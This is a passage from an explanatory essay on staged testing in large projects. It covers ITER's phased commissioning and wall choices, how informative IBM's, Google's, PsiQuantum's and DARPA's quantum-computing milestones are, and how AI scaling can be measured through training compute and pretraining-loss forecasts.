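The hydrogen plasmas will nearly all be in the L-mode, the ordinary state with poorer confinement, which is easier to produce and control.

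Radioactivity explains much of this order. Hydrogen plasmas produce hardly any neutrons, but deuterium nuclei fuse with one another often enough for the resulting neutrons to make the vessel radioactive. The team will therefore go to full magnetic field before using deuterium. The main forces on components inside the vessel during a disruption are proportional to the plasma current times the magnetic field, so at 7.5 MA and full field they reach half their maximum. If a part fails at that point, people can still go in and repair it.

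When ITER later runs at 500 megawatts, it will produce more neutrons in one second than the deuterium experiments are allowed to produce in total. Even so, the deuterium experiments must end at least ten months before the phase does, so that the radioactivity can decay before crews go in to replace the wall. The operators will use those months to run the highest-current experiments, in hydrogen.

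The energy stored in a magnetic field is proportional to the square of the current, so equal increases in current don't raise the energy equally. Going from 7.5 to 10 MA raises it by 78%, and going from 12.5 to 15 MA raises it by 44%. At each step the operators will retune the controls and test the system that protects the machine from disruptions. They cannot increase the magnetic field as gradually. The microwaves that heat the plasma have a fixed frequency and reliably heat its centre only at 2.65 and 5.3 tesla, so the field has to double in one step.

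In the deuterium experiments, physicists will try H-mode in ITER under reliable conditions for the first time. They will begin at 5 MA or less because bursts at the plasma's edge should not melt the divertor at that current. They will move to 7.5 MA only after showing that they can control the bursts. To do this, they will have 27 magnetic coils and four injectors that fire frozen pellets to trigger small bursts up to 60 times a second.

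The switch back to hydrogen will let ITER's team measure for the first time how much fuel the walls trap, a problem that surprised the JET team in 1997. The ITER team will also practise the cleaning methods they intend to use for tritium. Near the end of the phase, they will inject boron and neon enriched in particular isotopes, so they can later measure where each element settled on the wall tiles and compare the results with their models. These measurements will help them predict how much dust and trapped tritium there will be in DT-1, both of which matter for the safety case.

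### A wall without water

During this first phase, the vessel will have a temporary wall of tungsten-faced panels without water cooling. The panels absorb heat during a pulse and cool down afterwards, which limits strong heating to about 30 to 50 seconds. The final, water-cooled wall will replace the temporary one before DT-1.

The temporary wall lets operators learn to handle disruptions before a mistake could cause a water leak in the vessel. In a disruption, the plasma loses its heat within milliseconds, and then its current dies away. The falling current can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light. A beam of these runaway electrons can burn through the surface of a panel, and if the panel contains water, the leak could stop experiments for a long time. The temporary panels are solid blocks, so a beam could damage them but not cause a leak.

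ITER's defence is a set of 27 injectors that shatter large pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon and fire the fragments into the plasma, so that the plasma radiates its energy away more evenly. The operators will have to learn the right timing and mixture by experiment. Models of the first H-mode plasmas, at only 7.5 MA, give runaway currents of 3 to 5 MA in the worst cases. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues estimate in *Change of Wall Material from Beryllium to Tungsten in the New ITER Baseline* that a runaway beam of 2 to 4 MA could cause a leak in the final wall if it struck over about a tenth of a second, even if the panels around the ring shared the load equally. The panels might survive up to 9 MA if the beam struck within about a millisecond and many of them shared the load.

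The divertor, at the bottom of the vessel, is not expendable, because it will have its final water-cooled surfaces from the start. The operators therefore plan to use magnetic coils to push a collapsing plasma upwards, so that it hits the temporary wall. In simulations, the coils have to act at least 10 milliseconds before the collapse, so the team needs to detect a coming collapse earlier than that. They will practise at low currents first, where a plasma that hits the divertor instead should do negligible damage.

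The whole plan follows the same reasoning, which is to make the first mistakes where their consequences are small. A melted block is less serious than a water leak, and a broken part is easier to repair before the vessel becomes radioactive. However, the consequences are often small because the conditions leave out part of the hazard. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare disruptions in the first phase with those at full fusion power.

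| Hazard in a disruption | At full fusion power | In the first phase | Can the team demonstrate protection before DT-1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the current | 15 MA | 15 MA | Yes |
| Sudden loss of the plasma's heat | 350 MJ | 60 MJ | Partly |
| Runaways from the plasma's own hot electrons | Electrons above 100 million degrees | The same | Yes |
| Runaways started by decaying tritium | Present | Absent | No |
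| Runaways started by gamma rays from radioactive walls | Present | Absent | No |

### Tungsten instead of beryllium

The 2016 plan called for a wall of beryllium, a light metal that does little harm when some of it gets into the plasma. But beryllium melts at 1,287°C, far below tungsten's 3,422°C. Calculations suggested that the collapse of the current in a disruption could start to melt beryllium panels at about 7 MA, less than half of ITER's full current. The same method gives a threshold above 10 MA for tungsten, and newer three-dimensional simulations show only small melted areas even at 15 MA.

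Beryllium also erodes quickly. Crews might have had to replace many of the panels after three tritium campaigns, and the eroded metal would have trapped tritium. Because beryllium is toxic, protecting workers from it would have slowed assembly.

Tungsten's main disadvantage is that it radiates strongly. ITER's plasmas can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium. To reach Q = 10, the operators need to keep tungsten to a few atoms per 100,000 electrons. Heating the centre of the plasma helps prevent tungsten from building up there. On EAST, a Chinese tokamak, physicists tested this in plasmas resting against a tungsten surface. When they moved the microwave heating from the centre towards the edge, the plasma radiated away its energy and collapsed.

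Beryllium also removes stray oxygen from the vessel, but tungsten does not, so ITER's engineers have added a system that coats the inside with a thin layer of boron to remove the oxygen. As the boron wears away and settles elsewhere, it traps fuel, typically one to three hydrogen atoms for every ten of boron. This brings back some of the tritium trapping that the switch from beryllium to tungsten was meant to reduce, which is why the plan includes the cleaning experiments.

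Whether ITER can still reach Q = 10 depends on how much tungsten gets from the wall into the core. To estimate this, Loarte and colleagues model the thin plasma near the wall, calculate how much tungsten it knocks loose, and feed the result into a model of the whole plasma to see how much energy the tungsten radiates. In these simulations, the steep rise in temperature just inside the plasma's edge pushes tungsten outwards, so its density is much lower in the core than at the edge. With moderate amounts of tungsten coming off the wall, the simulated plasma needs only 50 megawatts of heating to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power.

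With the largest amounts of tungsten, the core radiates about 80 megawatts. The operators would need 70 to 90 megawatts of heating to keep the plasma in H-mode and hold the fusion power at 500 megawatts, which gives a Q of only about 5.6 to 7. Partly for this reason, the new plan raises the heating available in DT-1 from 73 megawatts to at least 103. The extra power would keep the experiments going while physicists learn to control the tungsten, but it would not by itself preserve Q = 10, because Q falls as the heating rises.

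In making this prediction, Loarte and colleagues also assume that physicists will already have found a way to run the H-mode without large edge bursts. They could not yet model the plasma, divertor and wall fully together, so they added the wall's tungsten as a separate input. Experiments on JET have shown the outward push at the edge, but few existing machines reach the conditions for it. The claim that Q = 10 remains reachable is reasonable, but it adds an uncertainty to those in the confinement formula, and JET's metal wall lowered confinement at first.

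### Bringing in tritium

After the first phase, crews will spend two years installing the final wall and other equipment, then ten months on testing. DT-1 will then run for five campaigns, each with 16 months of experiments and eight months of maintenance. Two beams of fast atoms will add 33 megawatts of heating.

The first campaign largely repeats the earlier experiments with the new equipment. The operators will heat hydrogen plasmas with more than 100 megawatts, which exposes the water-cooled panels to roughly the heat they will receive at Q = 10 while the vessel is still only slightly radioactive. They will then add tritium to hydrogen plasmas, raising its concentration and the current in steps, to test whether they can suppress the runaway electrons that tritium decay sets off. These tests fill one of the gaps in the table, but the operators can't test the effect of the gamma rays until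 fusion has made the walls radioactive.

The neutron limit for DT-1 is 1% of the neutrons ITER should produce over its lifetime. Loarte and colleagues equate it to about 550 pulses at full power, which is too few to develop each new kind of plasma in tritium by trial and error, so the operators will do most of that work in deuterium. In the second campaign, they will start with a few per cent tritium, raise the share to about half, and aim for more than 100 megawatts of fusion power at a plasma current of 10 MA. This target assumes only ordinary H-mode confinement.

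The physicists will use those results to calculate the conditions for Q = 10 and to predict how the equivalent plasma should behave in pure deuterium. In the third campaign, they will make the deuterium plasma first and go ahead with tritium only if it matches the prediction. Otherwise, they will correct the models and test a new prediction in deuterium. This is a restart condition in the strict sense, since a wrong prediction holds up the next step even if nothing has broken.

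The additional heating makes this method possible. Running H-mode in deuterium at 10 MA or more takes at least 100 megawatts of heating, which the 2016 plan did not provide. Under that plan, the operators would have moved to tritium at 7.5 MA and relied on alpha particles for some of the heating from then on. Even at Q = 2, alpha particles supply 40% as much heat as the external systems. The operators would therefore have had to optimise the fusion reactions at every step just to keep the plasma in H-mode, and they would have used up the machine's neutron budget much faster.

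The goal of the third campaign is to hold Q = 10 for only 50 seconds, about as long as the helium produced by fusion should take to reach a steady level. The current distribution in the plasma takes hundreds of seconds to settle, and instabilities may appear during that time. Yoon and colleagues expect the first attempt at a longer burn to fail. The fourth campaign is for finding a stable route to 300 seconds, and the fifth is for reaching 300 seconds repeatedly and running 250-megawatt pulses every half hour.

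Experts from ITER's seven members helped set this timetable. *Jointly preparing a new blueprint* (Loarte, 2024) reports that each member nominated five people, preferably younger people who would still be working when ITER runs. The experts concluded that a short burn at Q = 10 was possible by the third campaign.

The regulator will use DT-1 to decide the terms of DT-2. The team has to measure radiation levels around the machine, how much tritium stays in the vessel, how much of it they can remove, and how much dust forms. The limit for DT-2 is 86 times the DT-1 limit, but Loarte and colleagues state the licence may allow less. With a third beam, the operators will try to sustain the plasma for 3,000 seconds at Q of 5 or more, something a power plant would need to do routinely.

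### Delay, cost and untested conditions

The new plan delays the whole project, which is the clearest objection to it. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, replied that the project would have missed the 2025 date in any case. Most of the delay comes from the pandemic, the repairs and the licensing problems. The phases themselves add less than it appears from the dates, because the 2016 plan left ten years between first plasma and tritium and the new one leaves five. Abreu and Pitts argue that faster progress after start-up makes up for some of the lost time.

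The cost has risen too. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors warned that the European Union's share had grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, and doubted whether the EU could pay for its commitments, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. That increase covers much more than the phases, but a wall that will last 27 months adds to the expense. Engineers are trying to reduce that expense by using tungsten coatings and cheaper alloys on panels that are not expected to take the worst loads.

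The objection that the early phases test too little is harder to answer. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025) lists questions that the new plan leaves open, including how a full tungsten wall will affect fusion performance and whether more microwave heating can keep tungsten out of the core. It recommends studying them first in another tokamak that can use tritium, which would be difficult to arrange now that JET has closed. ITER's staff have published a list of unresolved research questions and asked laboratories in the member countries to work on them (ITER, 2025).

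The most useful lessons from the temporary wall also come late, because the 15 MA tests take place at the end of the first phase, just before crews begin installing the final wall. *The ITER Tungsten First Wall*, by Hunt, Chen and colleagues, reports that factories have already made more than half of the blocks that will hold the final wall's panels, and that engineers have to design, test and manufacture the wall at the same time. The 15 MA tests can still change how operators run the machine, but they probably can't change much about the final wall.

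That matters because the final wall's design depends on the first phase going well. According to *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact* (2025), engineers need to design the wall for only a very small number of severe events, since operators should have learned to prevent the rest. If operators haven't learned this by the end of 2036, the project will have to choose between extending the first phase and putting a water-cooled wall at greater risk. Loarte and colleagues call the 15 MA demonstration an essential step before using tritium. After so many delays, the members may not be willing to pay for a longer first phase.

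### Assembly in late 2026

Assembly has gone well since the repairs and is six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to Guancha's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026). Preparing a module took 18 months in 2021, but Abreu and Pitts report 7.5 months for the first one installed after the repairs and 6.5 months for the second. Crews installed the seventh of the nine modules in a 24-hour operation on 25 and 26 November 2026, fitting it between two others with about five centimetres to spare on each side. Luo (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, describes how they paused at set points during the 30-metre descent to let the load stop swinging, and monitored it with tilt sensors, strain gauges and cameras.

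All the large components of the core are now on site. Europe finished its last section of the vacuum vessel in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). A new facility lets engineers cool and test some magnet coils before installing them, while faults are still fairly easy to reach.

In April 2026 the French regulator exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from fission-based rules for pressurised equipment. *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that magnetic forces, not pressure, determine how strong the vessel has to be. The regulator still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture, and ITER has to propose new technical criteria.

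ITER's governing council has endorsed the overall approach of the 2024 plan, but it has endorsed funding only through the end of 2028. That funding still needed approval from the member governments when Barabaschi (2025) wrote *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*. The project expects to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027. Crews will then weld the nine vessel sections into a ring, which the misshapen edges prevented them from doing in 2022.

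## Setting milestones that expose problems early: quantum computing roadmaps

ITER's team will spend about a decade bringing one machine to full power. Quantum computing companies can design and make a new chip within months, so they work through a series of processors, and several publish the series in advance as a roadmap. Each milestone on the roadmap is a result the company intends to reach, usually by a named year. Companies also use roadmaps to set investors' expectations, which affects the wording. A milestone is useful to engineers if it can reveal a fault while the design is still easy to change.

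### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone is best at exposing problems early when it isolates one unproven element, the builders could fail to meet it, and someone outside the company can check the result.

IBM isolated the cooling system for a larger quantum computer in a test it announced in August 2026. Its processors work only within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and a large machine will need more chips and cables than one of today's refrigerators can hold. Engineers joined two new cooling modules and cooled them before putting any processors inside. IBM reports that the pair reached 4 kelvin in less than five days and then went below 15 millikelvin. If the modules had stayed too warm, the engineers would have known that the fault was in the cooling and not in a chip. They planned to add processors later in the year.

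Builders can fail a milestone only if it sets a standard, preferably a numerical one. Almost any working chip would satisfy a promise to "demonstrate a modular processor", but builders could easily fall short of a promise to store a logical qubit with fewer than one error in a million cycles.

Outside checking matters because a company chooses which of its results to publish. One way a company can allow it is to let other people use its hardware. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports an experiment on an IBM processor that users can reach over the internet. The chip had 96 places where the smallest useful surface code would fit. Reading one qubit was no more accurate than a coin toss, so the researchers excluded the eight places that contained it. They tried the other 88 and chose the one with the fewest logical errors, so their result describes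 the best part of the chip. A computer that needed all the qubits would have to work around the faulty one.

### IBM's race to 1,121 qubits

IBM's first roadmap, published in 2020, set headline milestones of 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. IBM met all three on time. The last of these chips, Condor, was a serious test of manufacturing and wiring, with more than a mile of cable inside a single refrigerator. But IBM described its performance as comparable to that of the 433-qubit chip. On the day it announced Condor, IBM also introduced Heron, a processor with only 133 qubits but much lower error rates.

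Heron became the main product. IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing* lists the processors in service as Heron, in versions with 133 or 156 qubits, and Nighthawk, with 120. The largest of these has about a seventh as many qubits as Condor.

IBM returned to a smaller chip after Condor because extra qubits are of little use if a calculation goes wrong in its first few steps. Suppose, for illustration, that operations on pairs of qubits fail 1% of the time on Condor and 0.2% of the time on a 133-qubit chip. Pairing up all of Condor's qubits once takes 560 operations, and the chance that none of them fails is 0.99^560, or about 0.4%. On the smaller chip, the same step takes 66 operations and succeeds about 88% of the time.

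The qubit counts were milestones that IBM could have missed, and they exposed problems in making and wiring large chips. But they revealed very little about errors, which had become the main limit on useful calculations. A count also depends on which qubits the company includes. *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the next version of Nighthawk will have 520 programmable qubits and 2,034 physical qubits in total, so IBM could truthfully use either number for the same chip.

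A theoretical advance gave IBM another reason to change course. In 2024 its researchers published an error-correcting code that protects 12 logical qubits with 288 physical ones. They call it the gross code, because 144 of the physical qubits hold the data (the other 144 check for errors). Its code distance is 12, so it can correct any five simultaneous errors. To protect 12 logical qubits at distance 11, the surface code would need 2,892 physical qubits, about ten times as many. The gross code needs connections between distant parts of the chip, but each qubit in Condor or Heron connects only to two or three neighbours. IBM therefore stood to gain more from better connections than from tripling the qubit count again.

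### Loon, Kookaburra, Cockatoo and Starling

IBM's current roadmap, published in June 2025, introduces the parts of an error-corrected computer over several years. The table lists each step IBM describes alongside the fault it is best suited to reveal.

| Processor | Planned for | New element | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon | 2025 | Long-range couplers within a chip | Long connections lose energy or disturb other qubits |
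| Kookaburra | 2026 | Memory and logic in one module | Operations damage the stored information |
| Cockatoo | 2027 | Two linked modules | The link adds more errors than the code can correct |
| Starling, first version | 2028 | "Magic states" used across modules | The special states are too slow or too faulty |
| Starling, full size | 2029 | 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | Rare errors and faults that depend on size |

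IBM unveiled Loon in November 2025 as an experimental chip for testing error-correction hardware, according to PostQuantum's *IBM Unveils “Nighthawk” and “Loon” Quantum Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 120 qubit processor and software stack* quotes IBM's Ryan Mandelbaum saying that Loon tested all the new features together for the first time. That is reasonable if earlier chips had tested the features separately, because the combination is then the unproven part. But if Loon had performed badly, engineers would have had several possible causes to investigate. The long connections seem to need more work, since IBM's hardware page still described their low-loss wiring layer as in development in October 2026.

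Alongside Loon, IBM announced a fast decoder. A decoder has to keep up with the error checks. If each cycle takes one microsecond and the decoder needs two, then after a second of calculation it is half a second's worth of data behind, and the backlog keeps growing. IBM's decoder took less than 480 nanoseconds, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company reached this goal a year early. The test isolated one element, had a clear threshold and did not require a finished quantum computer.

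Kookaburra is the most important step so far because it has to operate on logical qubits as well as preserve them. IBM plans to attach a logical processing unit to the quantum memory. This unit is a small set of extra qubits that measures the stored logical qubits in chosen combinations. Each connection between the unit and the memory is a new path for errors. An informative experiment would measure how often the memory fails while the unit is idle and while it is working. If the errors rose sharply, IBM would know which part to redesign before it linked several modules.

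IBM's public wording does not require that experiment. In its roadmap entry for 2026, IBM promises to demonstrate "a single module comprising a logical processing unit plus a quantum memory", but gives no error rate. On a literal reading, a module would meet this milestone even if its logical qubits were less reliable than its physical ones.

By early December 2026, IBM had apparently not announced a finished Kookaburra or any measurements from one. In October, IBM (2026) said that its progress towards Starling "has remained on course", citing core hardware components and better decoding, but it gave no Kookaburra result. Kookaburra's absence from the list of available processors is weak evidence that it is unfinished, since IBM may never offer an experimental chip to customers. IBM also has until the end of the year to finish it. A delay would affect Cockatoo, the next step, which needs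 two Kookaburra modules in 2027.

Another IBM result from 2026 is easy to confuse with this milestone. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation that used 70 logical qubits and took about 15 minutes. Gibson reports that IBM's July experiments first ran on Heron, which has at most 156 qubits, so each logical qubit used little more than two physical qubits, compared with 24 in the gross code. The calculation was an achievement, but its logical qubits had much less protection against errors than the 200 planned for Starling, so comparing 70 with 200 would repeat the mistake of comparing chips by qubit count.

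Engineers have already begun testing the links that Cockatoo will need. *Meter-scale quantum interconnects between large quantum processors* (2026) describes two Nighthawk chips joined by four L-couplers, each with a superconducting cable about 80 centimetres long. Each end of the cable has a qubit whose frequency engineers can tune. One adjustable coupler connects this qubit to the cable and another connects it to an ordinary qubit on the chip, so they can switch on each connection only when they need it.

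According to Gibson, these links transfer a quantum state with 99.3% accuracy, against a target of 99.9%, so the error must fall sevenfold, from 0.7% to 0.1%. IBM learned this from chips without error-corrected memory, which makes the result easy to interpret. If it had first tried the links in Cockatoo, engineers would have had to separate link errors from errors in two new and complicated modules.

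The step to Starling is much larger. Its 200 logical qubits will need at least 17 blocks of 12, while Cockatoo will link only two modules. Starling must also perform operations that the code does not directly support, using magic states that it prepares on helper qubits, purifies and then uses up. IBM intends to try this with several modules in 2028, which is a useful intermediate step, although its roadmap doesn't give the exact number.

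Starling's target of 100 million operations is a numerical standard, which Kookaburra lacks. If each operation fails once in 100 million attempts, a calculation of that length has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. At one failure in a billion, the chance is 90%. Errors this rare hardly show up in short tests of two modules, so some of Starling's problems will probably go undetected until 2029.

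### Google's six error rates

Google's roadmap has six milestones. After the first, each names a logical error rate together with an approximate number of physical qubits.

| Milestone | Physical qubits | Logical error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculation beyond ordinary computers (2019) | 54 | none set |
| 2. Prototype logical qubit (2023) | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3. Long-lived logical qubit | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
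| 4. Operation between logical qubits | 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 5. Larger system | 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 6. Large error-corrected computer | 1 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Google narrowly met the second milestone. A logical qubit made from 49 physical qubits had errors in 2.9% of cycles, compared with 3.0% for one made from 17. With slightly worse physical qubits, the larger one would have had the higher error rate.

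The third milestone is an error rate of one in a million, which Google's engineers were still far from reaching in 2024. Because the milestone is an error rate, they can pursue it by adding qubits or improving them, and outsiders can follow their progress through the suppression factor.

These milestones have weaknesses of their own. Google has set no firm dates for the later ones, so it cannot be late in reaching them. The required error rate also stays at one in a million from the third milestone to the fifth, then drops ten-million-fold for the last. Rare bursts of correlated errors held Google's repetition code to about one error in ten billion cycles, a thousand times the final target. A team that did only what the milestones require could pass the third, fourth and fifth without encountering this error floor. Google's engineers found it years in advance through a cheap side experiment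 that was not one of the milestones.

The last step also depends on better qubits. At the 2024 suppression factor of 2.14, reaching one error in ten trillion would take a distance-69 code and 9,521 physical qubits per logical qubit. A million physical qubits would then provide only about 105 logical ones.

### Building at full scale from the start

PsiQuantum, a Californian company that uses particles of light as qubits, plans to build a machine with about a million physical qubits without first building a series of smaller computers. Its founders argue that useful applications need error correction, which requires roughly this many qubits, so smaller machines would have little commercial value. They also argue that existing semiconductor factories can make the optical chips, so the company should work on mass production, cooling and connections between chips from the start.

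The number is plausible for the surface code. On Google's 2024 figures, an error rate of one in ten billion requires 5,201 physical qubits per logical qubit, so 200 logical qubits would require just over a million. The argument for skipping smaller machines resembles the case for large steps in fusion, where building more small tokamaks can't produce a burning plasma. But the number of qubits a useful quantum computer needs falls as the theory improves. If codes like IBM's cut the requirement tenfold, a machine of 100,000 qubits might already be useful, and the case for skipping it would be weaker.

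PsiQuantum does test its components. *A manufacturable platform for photonic quantum computing* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for an operation that joins two light-based qubits and 99.7% for sending a qubit between chips. Those figures exclude photons lost before they reached a detector. Photon loss is one of the main obstacles to building a photonic quantum computer, so the measurements leave out much of the risk. Testing components separately also cannot reveal faults that appear only when thousands of them work together. PsiQuantum will first encounter such faults in a very expensive machine, so it needs outside review of its plans more than IBM does.

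### DARPA's three stages

The US military's research agency, DARPA, runs the most systematic outside check. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative began in July 2024 and asks whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA sets these requirements:

| Stage | What a company must provide | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A concept for a complete machine, with a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million |
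| B | A research plan, its risks, and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | Hardware and designs for a government team to test | $300 million |

Companies entered the six-month Stage A through written summaries and daylong presentations to a panel of US experts (DARPA, 2025). Stage B comes closest to requiring informative milestones, because each company must identify the ways its plan could fail and the prototype that would address each one. In Stage C, the government's team checks whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it would work as intended.

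DARPA chose 18 companies for Stage A in April 2025, as The Quantum Insider's *DARPA’s ‘Landscape Scan’ Identifies Companies Targeting Industrially Useful Quantum Computers* (2025) reports. By November, Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025) counted eleven in Stage B. On 8 October 2026 DARPA's list stood as follows:

- Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum
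- Stage B: Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing and Xanadu
- Stage A: Google and Quandela

Microsoft and PsiQuantum took a different route, having already reached the last phase of a pilot programme with the same technical goals as Stage C (DARPA's *Stage B Selection*). The other four moved up in October 2026. DARPA had reopened Stage A in March to organisations it had not yet funded, with a preference for new approaches (DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026)).

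It is harder to tell from DARPA's list which companies have stalled or left, and the list is a poor ranking of their technology. DARPA removes a company when it completes a stage and restores it only when it signs the next contract, so a missing company may have failed, or it may have succeeded and be waiting to sign. Two of the original entrants, Oxford Ionics and Atlantic Quantum, came off the list because they were bought, the first by IonQ and the second by Google. Rigetti said in November 2025 that it had not advanced to Stage B, and it was not on the list eleven months later. Google has some of the strongest published evidence on logical errors, but it joined Stage A in September 2025 and was still there more than a year later.

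DARPA does not intend the programme as a competition. Every company could pass, or none, so examiners have one less reason to favour the best of a weak field. The agency judges it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033. But DARPA says only that it will share its findings with other parts of the US government. The public learns which companies advanced, but not which risks worried the examiners or what they measured, so a rival about to make the same mistake gets no warning.

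The government is also not entirely neutral. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports that the department, which includes DARPA, has offered PsiQuantum a conditional loan of $150 million. If the loan goes ahead, the department will have a financial interest in a company that DARPA is testing.

### Milestones met, dropped and reworded

IBM has published the most dated milestones, so its record is the easiest to score.

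| IBM milestone | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021–2023 | Met on time |
| Kookaburra as a 4,158-qubit system | 2025 | Dropped |
| Loon | 2025 | Unveiled in November 2025 |
| Real-time decoder | 2026 | Met a year early |
| First examples of quantum advantage | 2026 | Announced in July 2026 |
| Nighthawk: 7,500 operations on up to three 120-qubit chips | 2026 | Met for operations, on one chip |
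| Kookaburra as one module of memory and logic | 2026 | No result announced |
| Nine linked Nighthawk chips | 2027 | Changed to two larger chips |

IBM said in 2025 that it had delivered every milestone on its roadmap, but that is true only of the revised roadmap. Quantum Outpost, a website that tracks companies' targets, notes that IBM effectively retired the 4,158-qubit system in favour of designs centred on error correction. IBM reused the system's name, Kookaburra, for a different machine with a later date, so someone reading only the current roadmap would not know that anything had changed. Dropping the old target was probably the right decision, for the same reasons that made Condor a dead end.

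"Quantum advantage" means doing a calculation better than any ordinary computer can, so a better conventional program can later overturn the claim. IBM and its partners published their circuits and results so that others could try. Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, considers the goal generally accepted as met. IBM's next target, showing an impact on industry by 2028, is much vaguer. IBM has set no number for it and has made it conditional on cooperation from other researchers, which would make a miss easy to excuse.

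The change to Nighthawk is the clearest recent case of a design that changed after a measurement. IBM had planned to link nine 120-qubit chips in 2027, for a total of 1,080 qubits. In November 2026 it announced that it would instead link two 520-qubit chips, for a total of 1,040. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes Ars Technica as calling this "stepping back a bit" on linking. The new design needs one link between chips, where the old one needed at least eight. At 99.3% accuracy per link, a state that crossed eight links in a row would arrive intact about 95% of the time, before counting other errors. The new plan relies much less on the links, which were the part furthest from its target, though IBM has not said that the link measurements prompted the change.

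Something similar may have happened in 2025. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *IBM outlines quantum computing roadmap through 2029, fault-tolerant systems*, said IBM had changed its roadmap and added Loon because it had discovered how hard it was to put several quantum computers together. This is an outsider's interpretation, and the new code would have required long-range couplers anyway.

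In both cases IBM revised the plan before the deadline arrived. The table contains no clear case of IBM changing a design because it had missed a milestone. Engineers should act on a bad measurement as soon as they have it, so early revision is often a sign that the tests are working. Revision becomes a problem when the old target disappears without an explanation, because outsiders then can't tell whether IBM learned something or quietly dropped a promise. IBM could prevent this by leaving retired milestones on the roadmap, each with the measurement or theoretical result that made it obsolete.

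## Dividing AI scaling into measurable steps

IBM's engineers could aim for 1,121 qubits because anyone can count the qubits on a chip. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring the step from one model to the next, and version numbers don't help because each company picks its own. A good unit would let developers set the size of a step before training and would relate consistently to what the model can do. Outsiders should also get the same measurement as the company. The main candidates are training compute, pretraining loss and an index built from many test results.

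### Training compute

Governments first used training compute to set thresholds for AI models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. By the usual rule of thumb for pretraining, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens.

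Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, much as tokamak operators know what current they will request. Large runs also need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could therefore see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict the resulting advance from these inputs.

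The difficulty is that the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with under 3 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule set at that level would have missed them. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could not have applied the rule accurately without Anthropic's records.

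Using more resources does not guarantee a larger advance either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Compute is a poor measure of how much a new model improves on earlier ones, though it is a reasonable measure of effort. It still limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

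### Forecasting the loss of a large run

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can forecast it. They train several small models with the same recipe, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve such as

L = E + A × C^(−b)

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the fit supplies the values of *E*, *A* and *b*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that power laws describe loss well over a very wide range of compute.

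The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | Measured |
| 10²¹ | 0.920 | Measured |
| 10²² | 0.856 | Measured |
| 10²³ | 0.805 | Forecast |
| 10²⁴ | 0.764 | Forecast |

The loss falls by 0.080 and then by 0.064, so the second drop is four-fifths of the first. If that pattern continues, the remaining drops add up to 0.256, which puts the floor at 0.60. With so few points, a small measurement error can change the forecast substantially. If the developer had measured 0.922 for the middle run, the forecast at 10²⁴ operations would be 0.753 and the floor would be 0.49. Real forecasts therefore use many more runs.

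The method has worked at large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast applies only to the recipe used in the small runs. A new recipe needs a new curve, just as JET's metal wall required new measurements of confinement. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, considers such experiments essential before a laboratory commits to a long and expensive run.

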